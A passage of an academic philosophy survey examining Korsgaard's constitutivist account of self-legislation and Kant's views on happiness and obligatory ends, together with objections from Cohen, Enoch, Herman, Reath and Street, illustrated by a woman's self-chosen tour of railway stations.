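Korsgaard argues that particularistic willing is impossible. To will particularistically is to choose an act for the sake of an end while thinking that the choice commits you to nothing in any other case, however similar. Her argument, which Garnett sets out from *Self-Constitution*, begins with a woman who wants to finish a letter and to go for a walk, but has time for only one. Some principle of hers favours the letter. If she regards this principle as just another force pushing her towards the letter, she is a spectator of the conflict inside her. To regard herself as the cause of what she does, she has to identify with the principle.

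A particularistic willer has no such principle. He can identify only with the impulse he is acting on, and another will soon replace it. Korsgaard concludes that he is "a mere heap, of unrelated impulses" and not an agent. He might try to distinguish himself from his impulses by thinking of each one, "I am the one who acts on that." Korsgaard replies that by "that" he can mean only the impulse he is acting on now. He is then thinking that he is the one acting on the impulse he is acting on, and he learns nothing from it.

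If this is right, anyone who wills an action treats it as worth doing for the sake of its end in all relevantly similar circumstances. A maxim, in Kant's terms, is the principle of an action, which combines the act with its end. Korsgaard uses "the categorical imperative" for the thin requirement to act only on maxims one can will as laws. She distinguishes it from the moral law, which allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as part of a shared scheme of cooperation.

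Garnett doubts that the argument establishes even the thin requirement. A person can identify with a desire about her desires, such as a wish that her love of walking would win, and this also makes her more than a spectator of her desires. Korsgaard might answer that she could step back from this desire too and see it as one more force. But she could step back from a principle in the same way. In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to act, and they act on whatever they identify with at that point.

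Garnett also uses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers, and she commits herself fully to keeping the child. She need not think that other mothers should do the same, or that she should with another child. She can still recognise what type of desire she has. Similarly, a small child knows that his blanket is a blanket, yet no other blanket will do, even an identical one.

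Korsgaard could say that the woman acts as this child's mother, and that this identity will also govern what she does tomorrow. That seems true, but it shows only that her commitment lasts, and a lasting commitment can still concern a single thing. To complete the railway tour, the woman must likewise follow the same plan on a great many Saturdays, but she need not think that anyone in her position should visit stations, or that she should visit those of the next country too. The argument against particularistic willing gives some support to the claim that agents need lasting commitments, but much less to the claim that they must legislate for all similar cases.

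### Where the first law comes from

Korsgaard herself raises a difficulty about self-legislation. A free will acts for reasons, and reasons derive from principles, so it must have a principle. The will would not be free if something outside it imposed that principle, so it must adopt the principle for itself. But until it has a principle, it has no reason to adopt one rather than another. Stern (2011), in an essay also titled *The Value of Humanity*, presents this as an antinomy, a conflict between two claims that both look compelling. The will has not legislated for itself if a law already binds it, but without such a law it has no rational basis for legislating.

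Kahn's *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* describes the difficulty as a regress. If someone adopted a principle at random, she did not give it to herself in the relevant sense. If she adopted it because of a further principle, we can ask why she adopted that one. The regress ends only at a principle about which it makes no sense to ask why a free person would choose it. Korsgaard's candidate is the categorical imperative in the thin sense, because it requires only that the will choose something with the form of a law. The will needs no reason to adopt this requirement, since meeting it is part of what legislating is.

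This stops the regress only because nobody chose the first law. The thin requirement also excludes very little, as Korsgaard admits. A person whose law is to act on the desire of the moment satisfies it, although she behaves like what Frankfurt calls a wanton. An egoist, whose law covers the interests of his whole life, satisfies it too. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law. Kahn concludes that everyone, even a wanton or an egoist, always acts on the thin requirement, so nobody can learn from it what she ought to do. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that self-legislation cannot be the fundamental source of reasons without becoming arbitrary, and that Korsgaard cannot justify the standards people are supposed to use to assess their practical identities.

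Korsgaard uses an example from Plato to argue that the form of a maxim can make it good or bad. She compares three maxims: to keep my own weapon because I want it, to refuse to return yours because I want it, and to refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is bad, though it has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the third. She infers that a good maxim is good because of how its act and purpose fit together.

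But an egoist could make it his law always to keep borrowed weapons that he wants. We can exclude his maxim only by asking whether *everyone* could accept it, and the thin requirement doesn't include that question. The woman's maxim of buying a timetable to see every station passes both tests. A maxim of buying a boat ticket to see every lighthouse also passes both, so neither test gives her a reason to prefer her own project.

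### Whether the lawgiver can repeal the law

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf argued that nobody has an obligation unless a lawgiver with authority imposes it. Korsgaard explains their point with a university department that requires its students to take logic. Students elsewhere may have equally good reasons to study logic, but the department does not require them to. She agrees that obligation needs a lawgiver, but thinks the lawgiver is each person's own mind. In her metaphor, the acting self concedes the right to govern to the thinking self, and people who disobey punish themselves with guilt and remorse.

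G. A. Cohen, who wrote a commentary for the book version of the lectures, objected that whoever makes a law can unmake it. Kant's agents do not have this power, because reason fixes the moral law and makes it the same for everyone. But Korsgaard's agents make laws that depend on how they conceive of themselves, and they can change those conceptions. In her example, students cannot abolish the logic requirement, but a man who was both the whole department and its only student could abolish it on the morning of the exam.

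Korsgaard replies by drawing on the argument against particularistic willing and on her point that willing an end covers later occasions too. If the woman cancels a trip merely because it is raining, we should doubt that she ever had a law rather than an inclination that lasted while the weather was good. To amend a law, she needs to point to a difference that matters by her own principles, such as an illness.

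*Self-Constitution* adds a case from Parfit, which Chappell discusses. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, plans to give away his land when he is older. He expects to be a conservative by then, so he arranges that only his wife can revoke the plan and makes her promise never to do so. Korsgaard asks why, if his wife can hold him to the plan, he cannot hold himself to it. In her view, he is treating his later opinions as something that will merely happen to him, when he ought to consider now whether they would be justified and identify with whichever view he finds right.

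This is a good answer to someone who predicts his own weakness and uses the prediction as an excuse. But it works only if the nobleman can be right or wrong about giving away his land. He can examine the arguments on both sides. When the woman examines her wish to stop visiting stations, she finds no reason to continue the tour and none against stopping. Korsgaard says the thinking self's job is to make "what is in any case a good idea" into law, much as the department does with logic. The tour was never a good idea in this sense, so even a conscientious legislator has no reason to refuse to repeal it.

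On Korsgaard's account, repealing one's own law does have a drawback, whereas a theory that requires only coherence would let the woman drop and resume the tour every day. Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who is always halfway through doing one thing when something else catches his attention. Someone who lived entirely like that would hardly have a will of her own. But the woman can drop the tour without becoming like Jeremy, as long as she keeps enough of her other commitments. Korsgaard has given her a reason not to give up everything, but that reason does not favour the tour over a job or a friendship.

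### The Mafioso and his code

Cohen also objects that the theory makes people's obligations depend on identities we condemn. His example, which Kong borrows, is a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and does not believe in keeping promises or relieving suffering for their own sake. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself and does it. He has stepped back from an impulse, consulted the description under which he values himself, and obeyed. If this is how obligations arise, he seems to have had an obligation to do the hideous thing.

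Korsgaard accepts that her theory, up to this point, has an element of relativism. To limit it, she argues from the need for a practical identity to the value of humanity, and her argument has roughly four steps:

1. A person cannot act unless she treats some impulse as a reason.
2. She cannot treat an impulse as a reason unless it fits some practical identity.
3. She needs such identities because she is a human being, a reflective animal that cannot act without reasons.
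4. So if she takes any of her identities to matter, she must take her humanity to matter as well.

The Mafioso could have had a different trade, but he had to have some conception of himself. Korsgaard says that his humanity, unlike his membership in the Mafia, is an identity he did not construct and could not conceivably reject. If he asks why his honour matters, he should eventually find that it matters because he himself matters.

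Stern thinks one version of this argument succeeds on its own terms, but its conclusion is modest because it concerns only what agents must value from their own point of view. Korsgaard thinks no stronger conclusion is available, and compares looking for the value of humanity from outside with cracking open someone's skull to find the colours she sees. The conclusion also covers only the Mafioso's own humanity, so it does not show that he must value the humanity of his victims.

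To extend her argument to the victims, Korsgaard adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no one could describe their sensations in a language that only they could ever understand. Meaning involves a rule that a speaker can get wrong, and if every use of a word counted as correct, there would be no rule. Korsgaard argues that reasons also involve a rule that someone can break, so they cannot be essentially private. As Stern reports, the philosopher John Skorupski objects that an egoist's reasons are not private in this sense, because other people can understand them without acting on them. The objection seems to apply to the Mafioso, since his victim may know exactly why the code requires killing him.

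Korsgaard does not claim that the Mafioso's code would have no force even if she could show that he must value everyone's humanity. She allows that a person's less fundamental laws may continue to exist alongside the moral law, and that the more fundamental law may not always win. Bagnoli (2009), in *The Mafioso Case*, takes the stricter view that immoralists are not fully autonomous agents, because proper reflection requires relating to others as having equal standing. This would answer Cohen if we could show that reflection as such has this requirement. But a Mafioso who thinks long and carefully about honour will say that the requirement is a moral opinion about how to reflect.

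Cohen also doubts that the loss of identity explains obligation at all. Downing quotes Cohen's description of identity as "a matter of loyalty and identification", and notes that Cohen regards some of his own wrong actions as typical of him. Someone who always lets his friends down wrongs them when he does so again, but he does not stop being himself. Korsgaard can reply that practical identity is about what a person values in himself, not what he typically does. But this reply does not cover people who have come to value their own unreliability.

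### How anyone can act badly

If a person makes an act her own by following the law, it is unclear how anyone could be the author of a wrong act. A murderer's movements would not be his doing, and nobody would be to blame. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, examines two replies from *Self-Constitution*.

One reply is that a bad action is a defective action, just as a house that leaks is defective because it shelters people badly, but is still a house. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, argues that an action is good if the person deliberates about it and chooses it in a way that unifies her. Unity comes in degrees, so a bad action can unify its agent poorly and still be an action.

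Garnett replies that Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing leaves no room for degrees, because on that argument an agent identifies either with a principle or with their impulses. But Korsgaard also claims that some principles unify people better than others. She would need a further argument to show that agents must aim at this stronger kind of unity, and Garnett finds that argument only implicit in the book.

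It is also not obvious that wicked people lack unity. Pauer-Studer points out that people often plan evil carefully and carry it out as well-organised agents. Chappell defends Korsgaard by arguing that effective villains, such as Shakespeare's Richard III, are mostly fictional. For example, Hitler stayed in bed until ten and spent his mornings ranting at his generals, and Himmler devoted as much time as he could to designing uniforms and medals. After a query from Parfit, Chappell allows that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. A few such examples are weak evidence. Even if wicked leaders tend to be lazy, laziness rather than wickedness may make them ineffective, and plenty of kind people are lazy too. Chappell also mentions the painter Paul Gauguin, who may have unified his life by leaving his family to paint in Tahiti, although he seems to have acted wrongly.

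Korsgaard's other reply is that a person can be governed by the wrong law. She takes the idea from Plato's *Republic*, which compares bad souls to cities with bad constitutions. A person may be ruled by honour, prudence, each passing desire or a single obsession. This describes the Mafioso well, but Pauer-Studer objects that it undermines Korsgaard's case for morality, which depends on the claim that the categorical imperative is *the* law of a free will. If a free will can have some other law, we cannot infer that a free agent is committed to morality.

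Korsgaard could answer that all these people satisfy the categorical imperative in the thin sense, and that their laws cover too little. This answer allows for autonomous wrongdoing, but it makes the case for morality depend entirely on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, which Skorupski's objection threatens.

Pauer-Studer solves the problem by giving up the claim that morality is part of agency as such. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways by mistake has broken a rule but is still playing. If she keeps doing it, her opponent may conclude that she has stopped playing chess. A person can likewise break moral rules and still be a moral agent, but if she rejects morality altogether, she is no longer a moral agent, though she is still an agent. Pauer-Studer thinks we all have reason to accept morality, because other people's actions affect us and we would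 otherwise be at the mercy of their arbitrary wills. An agent whom nobody could harm might not have this reason.

### Whether anyone needs a reason to be an agent

Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind agents because following them is part of what it is to act. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to every version of this view, arguing that normativity cannot come from what is constitutive of action. Chess has a constitutive aim, since nobody is playing unless she is trying to checkmate her opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct. But the correct move matters only if the player has a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, she should leave, however good her next move would be.

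Enoch then imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that nobody can act without aiming to constitute himself, he can reply that he doesn't care whether he acts. He is content to perform "shmactions", which resemble actions but lack that aim. Enoch concludes that the standards of agency have authority only over those who have a reason to be agents, and that these standards cannot supply that reason.

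The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two grounds for this. First, anyone who takes part in any other practice is also exercising agency. Second, a chess player can step outside chess to ask whether to play, but nobody can step outside agency to ask whether to be an agent, because asking for reasons is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent who argues with us is therefore an agent. A creature that was truly indifferent to agency might utter the same sounds, but they would pose no challenge.

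Enoch answers that a person may be unable to leave the game and still play it without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero replies that this, too, relies on a false comparison. A man with a gun to his head can move chess pieces without caring about winning, and so merely pretend to play chess. But pretending is itself an intentional act, so a man who pretends to be an agent is one. Ferrero adds that Enoch's objection may apply to everything, because if we found a wider activity that included both agents and shmagents, we could imagine someone indifferent to that as well.

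None of this shows that the standards of agency have authority. Silverstein, who defends constitutivism, points out in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that inescapability usually makes questions about what one should do seem out of place. If I am falling from a great height and cannot stop, it is pointless to ask whether I should be falling, and my inability to stop does not show that I should. Ferrero concedes that constitutivism disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. It shows that nobody can coherently press the challenge, but not that the challenge is mistaken.

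Silverstein also denies that agency is inescapable. People leave it whenever they fall asleep, and they can leave it on purpose by taking a pill. Taking the pill is itself an action, but he argues that this doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in his office in order to leave it doesn't make the office inescapable.

He thinks constitutivists should rely instead on the connection between agency and reasons. When an agent asks whether to remain an agent, she is asking a practical question, just as she is when she asks whether to have a third martini. The standards of agency can settle it, and sometimes the answer is no, as when a soldier should throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Someone outside agency does not reason practically, so he cannot ask what he has reason to do. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018)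 similarly argues that the nature of agency could ground reasons for agents even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

This is a better answer to Enoch than inescapability, because it explains why we have reasons for as long as we remain agents, even though we could stop being agents. But it does not show that the standards of agency determine what those reasons are. Regan could agree that only agents can ask what to do, and still hold that the right answer depends on which ends are good. Enoch's question also arises for coherence. We can imagine someone whose plans guide him much as intentions do, but who sees nothing wrong in keeping a plan while refusing to take the necessary means. He could ask why he should have intentions instead.

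Suppose constitutivists can answer all these questions, and the woman must meet the standards of agency. Those standards require her to pursue her ends effectively and to keep enough of them to remain a single person. But she is equally an agent whether she buys the timetable, drops the tour or goes to see lighthouses, so the standards don't determine whether visiting stations should be one of her ends.

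### The order inside the agent

Korsgaard's account of self-constitution rejects a prior order of independent facts about value. On her view, an object or desire gives someone a reason only once a reflective agent endorses it. But she brings back a prior order of ends that reason requires of every agent. We must each aim to be a unified agent and, if her argument from practical identity succeeds, value our own humanity. We don't adopt these ends by deciding to, and we can't repeal them as the woman can repeal her tour. Korsgaard finds them in the structure of the agent, whereas Kant found his required ends in duty.

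Her account also comes close to relying on an end we have by nature. She describes human beings as animals that need a practical identity, and says it is "simply a fact about human nature" that we obligate ourselves. Such a fact could explain why people feel bound by their projects. But to show that neglecting a project is a mistake, she has to treat unity as a standard people can fall short of, not only as something they need or want.

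## Happiness and duty as ends we do not choose

Korsgaard looks for unchosen ends in the structure of the agent. Kant proposes one's own happiness, which he thinks human beings have as an end by nature, and two ends that duty requires, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. If he is right, the woman who decided to tour railway stations already has one end she did not choose and ought to have two others. One of these three ends might bind her to the tour in a way that her decision could not.

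### Happiness as an end by nature

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant sorts imperatives by the kind of end they depend on. Some tell a person how to reach an end she may or may not have. For example, to bisect a line she must draw two arcs from its endpoints, but she may never want to bisect one. Kant calls such imperatives problematic because the end is merely possible. Counsels of prudence tell her how to become happy, and he calls them assertoric because they presuppose an end she actually has. Moral commands don't depend on any further end, and he calls them apodictic, or necessary.

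Kant strengthened his claim about happiness between the first two editions of the *Groundwork*. In 1785 he wrote that the aim of happiness belongs to a human being's nature. In 1786 he changed "nature" to "essence" and added that we can presuppose the aim a priori, without consulting experience. The claim is therefore not an empirical generalisation that counterexamples could refute. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he bases it on the fact that we are finite. A finite rational being has needs and does not start out satisfied with its whole existence, so it inevitably faces the problem of how to become satisfied.

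Advice to be happy is hard to act on. Kant thinks of happiness as a complete whole, the greatest possible welfare now and at every future time, but people can learn only from experience what might belong to it. If someone wills wealth, it may bring her envy and harassment. Knowledge may only show her more clearly the evils she cannot avoid, and a long life may be a long misery. Even good health may do her harm, since discomfort has kept many people from excesses. She would have to be omniscient to be certain what would make her happy. Without omniscience, people can only follow rules about diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which promote welfare on average. Kant concludes that such rules of prudence are, strictly speaking, only advice.

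This argument from vagueness proves less than he suggests. Physicians are often unsure which treatment will cure a patient, but they still ought to choose the one the evidence favours. Kant says that if we could specify the means to happiness with certainty, imperatives of prudence would be analytic, like those of skill. But he also gives a better reason for calling them counsels. A counsel of prudence is valid only if the person counts the thing in question as part of her happiness, and this would be true even if she were omniscient.

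Vagueness also gives people excuses. Kant describes a man with gout who enjoys a treat that is bad for him, reasoning that the happiness health is supposed to bring may never arrive. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, finds the example muddled. If the man has good reason to doubt that health will make him happy, then eating the treat is to that extent rational. She suspects that Kant was thinking of someone who is rationalising. Even so, she takes the example to show that Kant thought people could resist prudence, which must be possible if prudence is to be a norm at all.

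### Wanting happiness, willing it and having to will it

Kant says that we "have" the end of happiness, and Korsgaard asks in her 2024 paper whether this means that we want it or that we will it. It could also mean that we are required to will it, whether or not we do. These readings have different implications for a person who neglects her own happiness. If she merely wants it, she may be making no mistake. If she wills it but refuses the means, she is incoherent, though she could become coherent by giving up the end, if that were possible. Lacking the end would itself be a mistake only if she were required to will it.

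In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that nobody has a duty to pursue her own happiness, because a duty constrains people to adopt an end reluctantly and everyone already seeks happiness. English translations word this last point differently. In Thomas Abbott's translation, happiness is what a man "inevitably wills", while in the one Korsgaard quotes, it is what everyone "wants unavoidably". Kant does allow that we may have an indirect duty to avoid poverty and pain, since they tempt people to do wrong, but he says that the end is then the person's morality and not her happiness.

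If Kant means only that everyone wants happiness, his claim faces Korsgaard's general point that merely wanting something gives rise to no imperative. In her 1999 lecture, she adds two objections. First, people also cannot help wanting to satisfy their physical needs, yet Kant has no special class of imperatives for these. Second, the desire for happiness would be just one of a person's many desires, with nothing to show that it should take priority over the others.

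If Kant means that everyone *wills* happiness, he seems to contradict himself. He claims that only I can make something my end. His point is that other people cannot force an end on me, but Korsgaard thinks the claim also excludes ends that nature sets for us. The text supports her, because a few pages later Kant writes that having an end is an act of freedom and not an effect of nature. But soon after that, he says that all men have their own happiness as an end through an impulse of their nature.

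Korsgaard also argues that if people inevitably pursue happiness, there can be no imperative of prudence, just as there can be no duty. This follows if people always do whatever they believe will make them happy, but not if they always have the end and sometimes neglect the means. Counsels of prudence prescribe means, and the man with gout may will his own happiness and still eat the treat. But someone who cannot help having happiness as an end cannot be under an imperative to adopt it.

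The remaining possibility is that reason requires us to seek happiness. Korsgaard points out that such an imperative would not be hypothetical, because it would tell people which end to have. In the 1999 lecture, she places it somewhere between Kant's hypothetical and categorical imperatives. Like a categorical imperative, it would apply whatever else a person wanted, but it would have to give way to morality. An imperative of this kind is coherent, but a defender would have to explain what grounds it, and the fact that people seek happiness anyway would not be enough.

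Korsgaard argues that a maximum of satisfaction is a substantive conception of the good, which needs its own defence. If she is right, happiness needs a separate ground even if it is only the sum of the things a person already wants. She directs most of her lecture against philosophers and social scientists who believe both that reason only finds means and that rational people maximise their satisfaction. She argues that these beliefs are inconsistent, because getting the most satisfaction overall may require a person to sacrifice something she wants very much. The usual reply is that she doesn't *really* want it. This is true of someone about to drink white vinegar because he thinks it is vodka. But an addict plainly does want heroin, and to say that he doesn't really want it is a disguised way of saying that he ought not to. Korsgaard also doubts that the nature of willing could supply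 the defence, since it isn't plausible that people determine their own actions only when they aim at the most satisfaction.

### The best defence of Kant

Some recent scholars think that prudence has its own authority. Kohl, in *The Normativity of Prudence*, argues that our empirical nature is itself a source of norms, because we desire happiness unconditionally. *Prudential Reason in Kant's Anthropology*, drawing on Kant's lectures, describes prudence as a distinct rational capacity concerned with one's own well-being. On this reading, prudential norms count as reasons without prior moral approval, although moral norms can override them. A defender of either view can accept that prudence falls between Kant's two categories but deny that this is a confusion.

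The conflict with freedom is harder to resolve, but Kant's reply to the philosopher Christian Garve may help. Garve had objected that Kant's ethics destroyed every incentive that could move a human being to act. According to Forman's *Kant's Moderate Cynicism and the Harmony between Virtue and Worldly Happiness*, Kant answered that human beings cannot renounce happiness, their natural end, but must disregard it entirely when duty commands. People can disregard a concern they can't get rid of, as a judge may disregard her affection for a defendant. So perhaps nature gives everyone a standing concern for happiness, and each person freely decides what to pursue as part of it and when to set it aside. This interpretation removes the contradiction, but only by using "end" in two senses, since nobody adopts a standing concern the way the woman adopted her tour.

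The defence also needs to explain why someone who neglects her happiness is mistaken and not just unlucky in her temperament. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes prudence as the insight to unite all one's aims to one's own enduring advantage. Anyone with many aims has to fit them into one life, and can do so well or badly, so it is plausible that prudence involves real norms. But some people fit their aims together around a cause or a child, in ways that leave them considerably worse off, and it is not obvious that they are reasoning badly.

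Even if the defence succeeds, happiness provides very little order among ends. It does not rank stations above lighthouses until we know what a particular person needs and enjoys, and the woman is no more drawn to one than to the other. She might say that she has made the tour part of her happiness. If she can do this just by deciding, then happiness adds nothing to her decision, and the bootstrapping objection still applies. If her happiness depends on needs and inclinations that she can't change by deciding, the tour has no claim on her until she begins to enjoy it.

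### Why Kant thinks some ends must be duties

Kant's argument for ends that are duties starts from the claim about freedom that caused trouble for happiness. Kant gives it in a few lines, which we can set out in six steps:

1. Every free action has an end.
2. Nobody can have an end without making it her own, and this is a free act.
3. If no ends were duties, practical reason could treat every end as valid only as a means to some other end.
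4. A categorical imperative would then be impossible.
5. But there must be a categorical imperative, since to suppose otherwise "destroys all moral philosophy".
6. So some ends are duties.

The third step looks false. Nobody has a duty to play the cello, but a cellist may play for the sake of playing. Kant may mean that reason has an interest in such an end only through something else, presumably the cellist's happiness. Korsgaard finds a similar view in his other writings, where he treats inclinations as personal tastes that are no evidence of whether their objects are good, so that our reason to satisfy them is that doing so will make us happy. She considers this account inadequate, and notes that Kant apparently denies that even physical pain is a sign that something is wrong with our bodies. If the cellist enjoys the music partly because he hears how good it is, then reason has some interest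 in his end apart from his happiness, and the third step fails.

The fourth step is also open to doubt, because an unconditional command might restrict what people do without giving them any end. Under Kant's own theory of law, each person may choose her ends as long as her freedom is compatible with everyone else's. A rule against deceitful promises could restrict the pursuit of every end in the same way. Kant would answer that someone who obeys the rule is also acting, so she must have an end in obeying it. He adds that inclinations tempt people towards ends that conflict with duty, and that reason can resist them only by setting an opposing end. This shows at most that a moral agent needs some end that does not come from inclination. That end might simply be to act rightly, so the argument does not establish a duty to develop her talents or make other people happy.

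The fifth step limits whom the argument can persuade. Kant starts from the premise that morality makes unconditional demands and infers that there are ends we must have, so a person who doubts the premise has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Kant has separate arguments for the two particular ends. He says that the power to set ends distinguishes human beings from animals, and infers that we have a duty to cultivate our abilities so that we can pursue whatever ends we may come to have. Perfection also includes moral perfection, which is doing one's duty because it is one's duty. The perfection we have a duty to pursue must be our own, because another person's perfection consists in his setting ends by his own idea of duty, and nobody else can do that for him.

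Kant bases the duty to promote other people's happiness partly on our concern for our own, which he says cannot be a duty. We each want others to love us and to help us when we are in trouble, and so we make ourselves an end for them. We can will this as a universal law only if we make them our ends too. Our concern for our own happiness would not produce the duty without the demand that we will our maxims as universal laws.

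Both duties leave much open. No principle of reason specifies how far someone must develop her abilities, and Kant says people's different circumstances make the choice of occupation largely arbitrary. Other people decide for themselves what their happiness consists in, although I may decline to provide things I don't think will make them happy, unless they have a right to them. We still need an account of how such broad ends could give anyone a reason to pursue something as particular as the cello or a railway tour.

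### How a required end could support an optional one

Herman, in *Obligatory Ends*, reconstructs Kant's argument to explain how we can have an end we did not choose. She compares the will to the powers that come with certain social roles. A teacher has the power to assign grades by merit. If she raises a student's grade because she likes him, she misuses that power, but she is still exercising it and could not raise the grade without it. Herman calls this a norm-constituted power, because a standard of correct use is part of what the power is. She thinks the will is a power to act for reasons and has its own standard of correct use. A teacher can stop teaching, but anyone who acts for a purpose is using her will, so everyone who acts has the end of willing correctly.

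Willing correctly takes preparation. People mistakenly regard their own case as unique, or fail to notice what they are assuming. To guard against these errors, they need information, imagination, self-control and a way of life that does not dull their judgment. Herman derives the duty to perfect oneself from this need. She says it would be silly to require that every choice aim at improving one's reasoning. She has lunch with a friend, for example, because she expects to enjoy it. The required end instead explains why enjoyment and friendship can justify an action at all. They are good kinds of thing for a rational being to have in her life, and people who get no pleasure from anything, as in depression, find it hard to think clearly.

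Herman's explanation may seem to put things in the wrong order. Regan would say that friendship is good and that this is reason enough to have lunch with a friend. It would be strange if we had less reason to see our friends once someone invented a pill that kept lonely people lucid. Herman could reply that the happiness of others is also a required end. She argues that our own ability to reason depends on the people around us, and that we affect their abilities mostly through their happiness. She adds that a child who remains cold towards other people's well-being may become unable to love. These are good reasons to care about the people we live among. They are weaker for distant strangers, whom Herman leaves largely to public institutions that we support with a fair share, and weaker still for a self-sufficient recluse. She offers the psychological story as a caution to sceptics, not as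 proof of objective value.

If, as Herman holds, reason requires the woman to keep her abilities in good order, she has some reason to take up a project like touring the stations, which takes planning and patience and may teach her something about her country. This gives her no reason to choose stations over lighthouses, so she is like the shopper choosing between two equally good cans of beans. Herman might therefore deny that a harmless and moderately absorbing project could have nothing in its favour. If the tour were so dull that it weakened her abilities, that would count against it.

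### Setting an optional end through reason

Reath tries to explain how people can choose optional ends rationally when reason does not prescribe any particular ones. He develops Thomas Hill's idea of deep deliberation to explain how people judge that an end is worth adopting. A person considering a project asks whether she could justify it to herself, now and later, and whether she would be satisfied with the person it made her. She also gives some weight to what others think of it. Reath holds that these procedures determine what is worthwhile. In his view, a consideration is a good reason for adopting an end if it survives this scrutiny, and no further fact about value makes it one.

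Someone who believes in independent values will object that being satisfied with one's choice is arbitrary unless the end has real merits. Reath answers that features of an activity first attract us because of our interests, and that scrutiny then determines how much those features count as reasons. People therefore have something to deliberate about, but it comes from their interests, much as the content of happiness comes from inclinations. Reath also allows that a criminal might be satisfied on reflection with a life of skill and daring, and he relies on moral criteria to explain why such a life is not fully good.

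If Reath is right, Kant's third step is mistaken, because optional final ends can have the support of reason even if no end is a duty. Herman might reply that Reath's deliberators do have an end they never chose, since they all want their choices to survive scrutiny. Hill calls this a "procedural second-order concern" and believes Kant would not call someone who lacked it fully rational. Reath is more cautious and says he has not established that every rational agent must have it. Even if every agent must, a concern to choose well is a much thinner end than one's own perfection or the happiness of others. To derive those ends from it, we need facts about human beings, such as that they make mistakes and depend on one another.

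Reath compares committing oneself to an end with passing a law. Drivers may already have good reasons to get their cars inspected every year. Once the law requires it, they have a reason that does not depend on the merits of inspection, and they can no longer excuse themselves by citing the expense. Similarly, a commitment to learning the piano rules out a passing lack of interest as an excuse. Reath thinks this account escapes the bootstrapping objection, because a "reason of commitment" adds nothing to the merits of the end. He says such a reason is close to what Broome calls a normative requirement, and admits that he vacillates between the two terms.

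The choice of term matters, because a requirement of Broome's kind gives nobody a reason to practise. A legal duty does give someone a reason to get the inspection, but it depends on an authority that the legislature did not create by passing that law. Reath finds the corresponding authority in norms that are basic to rational agency, so on his account a person does not choose to have the power to bind herself, though she chooses what to use it on. If Herman is right that the woman can find something worthwhile in the tour, she could use this power on stations. Her decision would then add something that the prior order had left open, but the decision alone would not bind her.

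### Inescapable ends and authoritative ends

An end is inescapable if an agent cannot avoid having it, and authoritative if she makes a mistake when she neglects it. Kant regards our own happiness as an inescapable end. He regards the happiness of others as authoritative but easy to escape, since many people never make a stranger's welfare their end. He argues that an inescapable end can't be a duty, because we can have a duty to adopt only ends that we might otherwise not have.

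Herman's end of willing correctly is supposed to be both inevitable and a duty. By Kant's reasoning, it seems too inevitable to be a duty. She can answer that although everyone has this end, people often fail to live up to it, so they still need to constrain themselves. But the same is true of happiness, as Kant's example of the man with gout shows. If an end were authoritative whenever people could not avoid having it and could fail to pursue it well, we would have an obligation to make ourselves happy, which Kant denies.

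Kant therefore needs another difference between the two ends, and he suggests one in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He argues that even if all finite rational beings agreed completely about what gave them pleasure and how to get it, the principle of pursuing their own happiness would not be a practical law, because their agreement would be contingent. A standard that belongs to willing as such would apply to them whatever they enjoyed. This explains why he ranks morality above prudence, but it does not show that prudence has no authority. A norm that depends on human needs could still bind everyone who has those needs. The woman might then be making a mistake if she ruined her health to reach the last few stations, but not if she gave them up for lighthouses.

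## Accounts that do without a prior order, or limit what choice can do

Kant, Herman and Korsgaard each rely on at least one end that nobody chose. Sharon Street thinks people can have reasons even if there is no end that reason requires everyone to have, because each person's reasons depend on what that person values. Harry Frankfurt gives a similar role to what people cannot help caring about. Ruth Chang accepts that many of our reasons exist before we choose, but argues that when they leave a choice open, we can create new ones by an act of will.

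### Reasons from what a person values

Constructivists hold that claims about justice or reasons are true because of something in our own thinking, not because of independent facts. Philosophers usually define the view by a procedure. In John Rawls's theory, for example, the principles of justice are those people would agree to under fair conditions. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, instead defines it by the practical standpoint, the point of view of anyone who takes some things to count in favour of others. On her account, a claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows from that person's standpoint and the ordinary facts.

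Korsgaard starts from the same standpoint and argues that anyone who occupies it must value humanity. Street denies this, and so calls her own view Humean. She thinks valuing things does not in itself commit a person to any particular end.

Suppose a father values his daughter's company, and she visits less often because he lectures her. What he values gives him a reason to stop, even if this has never occurred to him. If he thinks he has no such reason, he is mistaken by a standard set by his own attitudes. So Street can explain how neglecting an end can be a mistake without supposing that everyone must share that end.

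Her theory helps less with an end someone has only just chosen. It derives reasons from judgments about what counts in favour of what, and a decision is not such a judgment. Wallace's man, for example, decides to buy rum while judging that he should not. If the woman decided to tour the railway stations without coming to think that anything favoured it, her standpoint contains no new judgment from which a reason could follow.

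Suppose that in deciding she also came to regard seeing a new station as a reason to travel. Her other values neither imply this judgment nor conflict with it. If her reasons must follow from her other values, she still has no reason to go. But if a judgment about reasons only has to survive scrutiny in the light of her other values, she does have a reason. She would equally have had a reason to visit lighthouses if she had made that judgment instead. This weaker test would let people give themselves reasons merely by starting to believe that they had them, which looks like bootstrapping with a belief in place of an intention.

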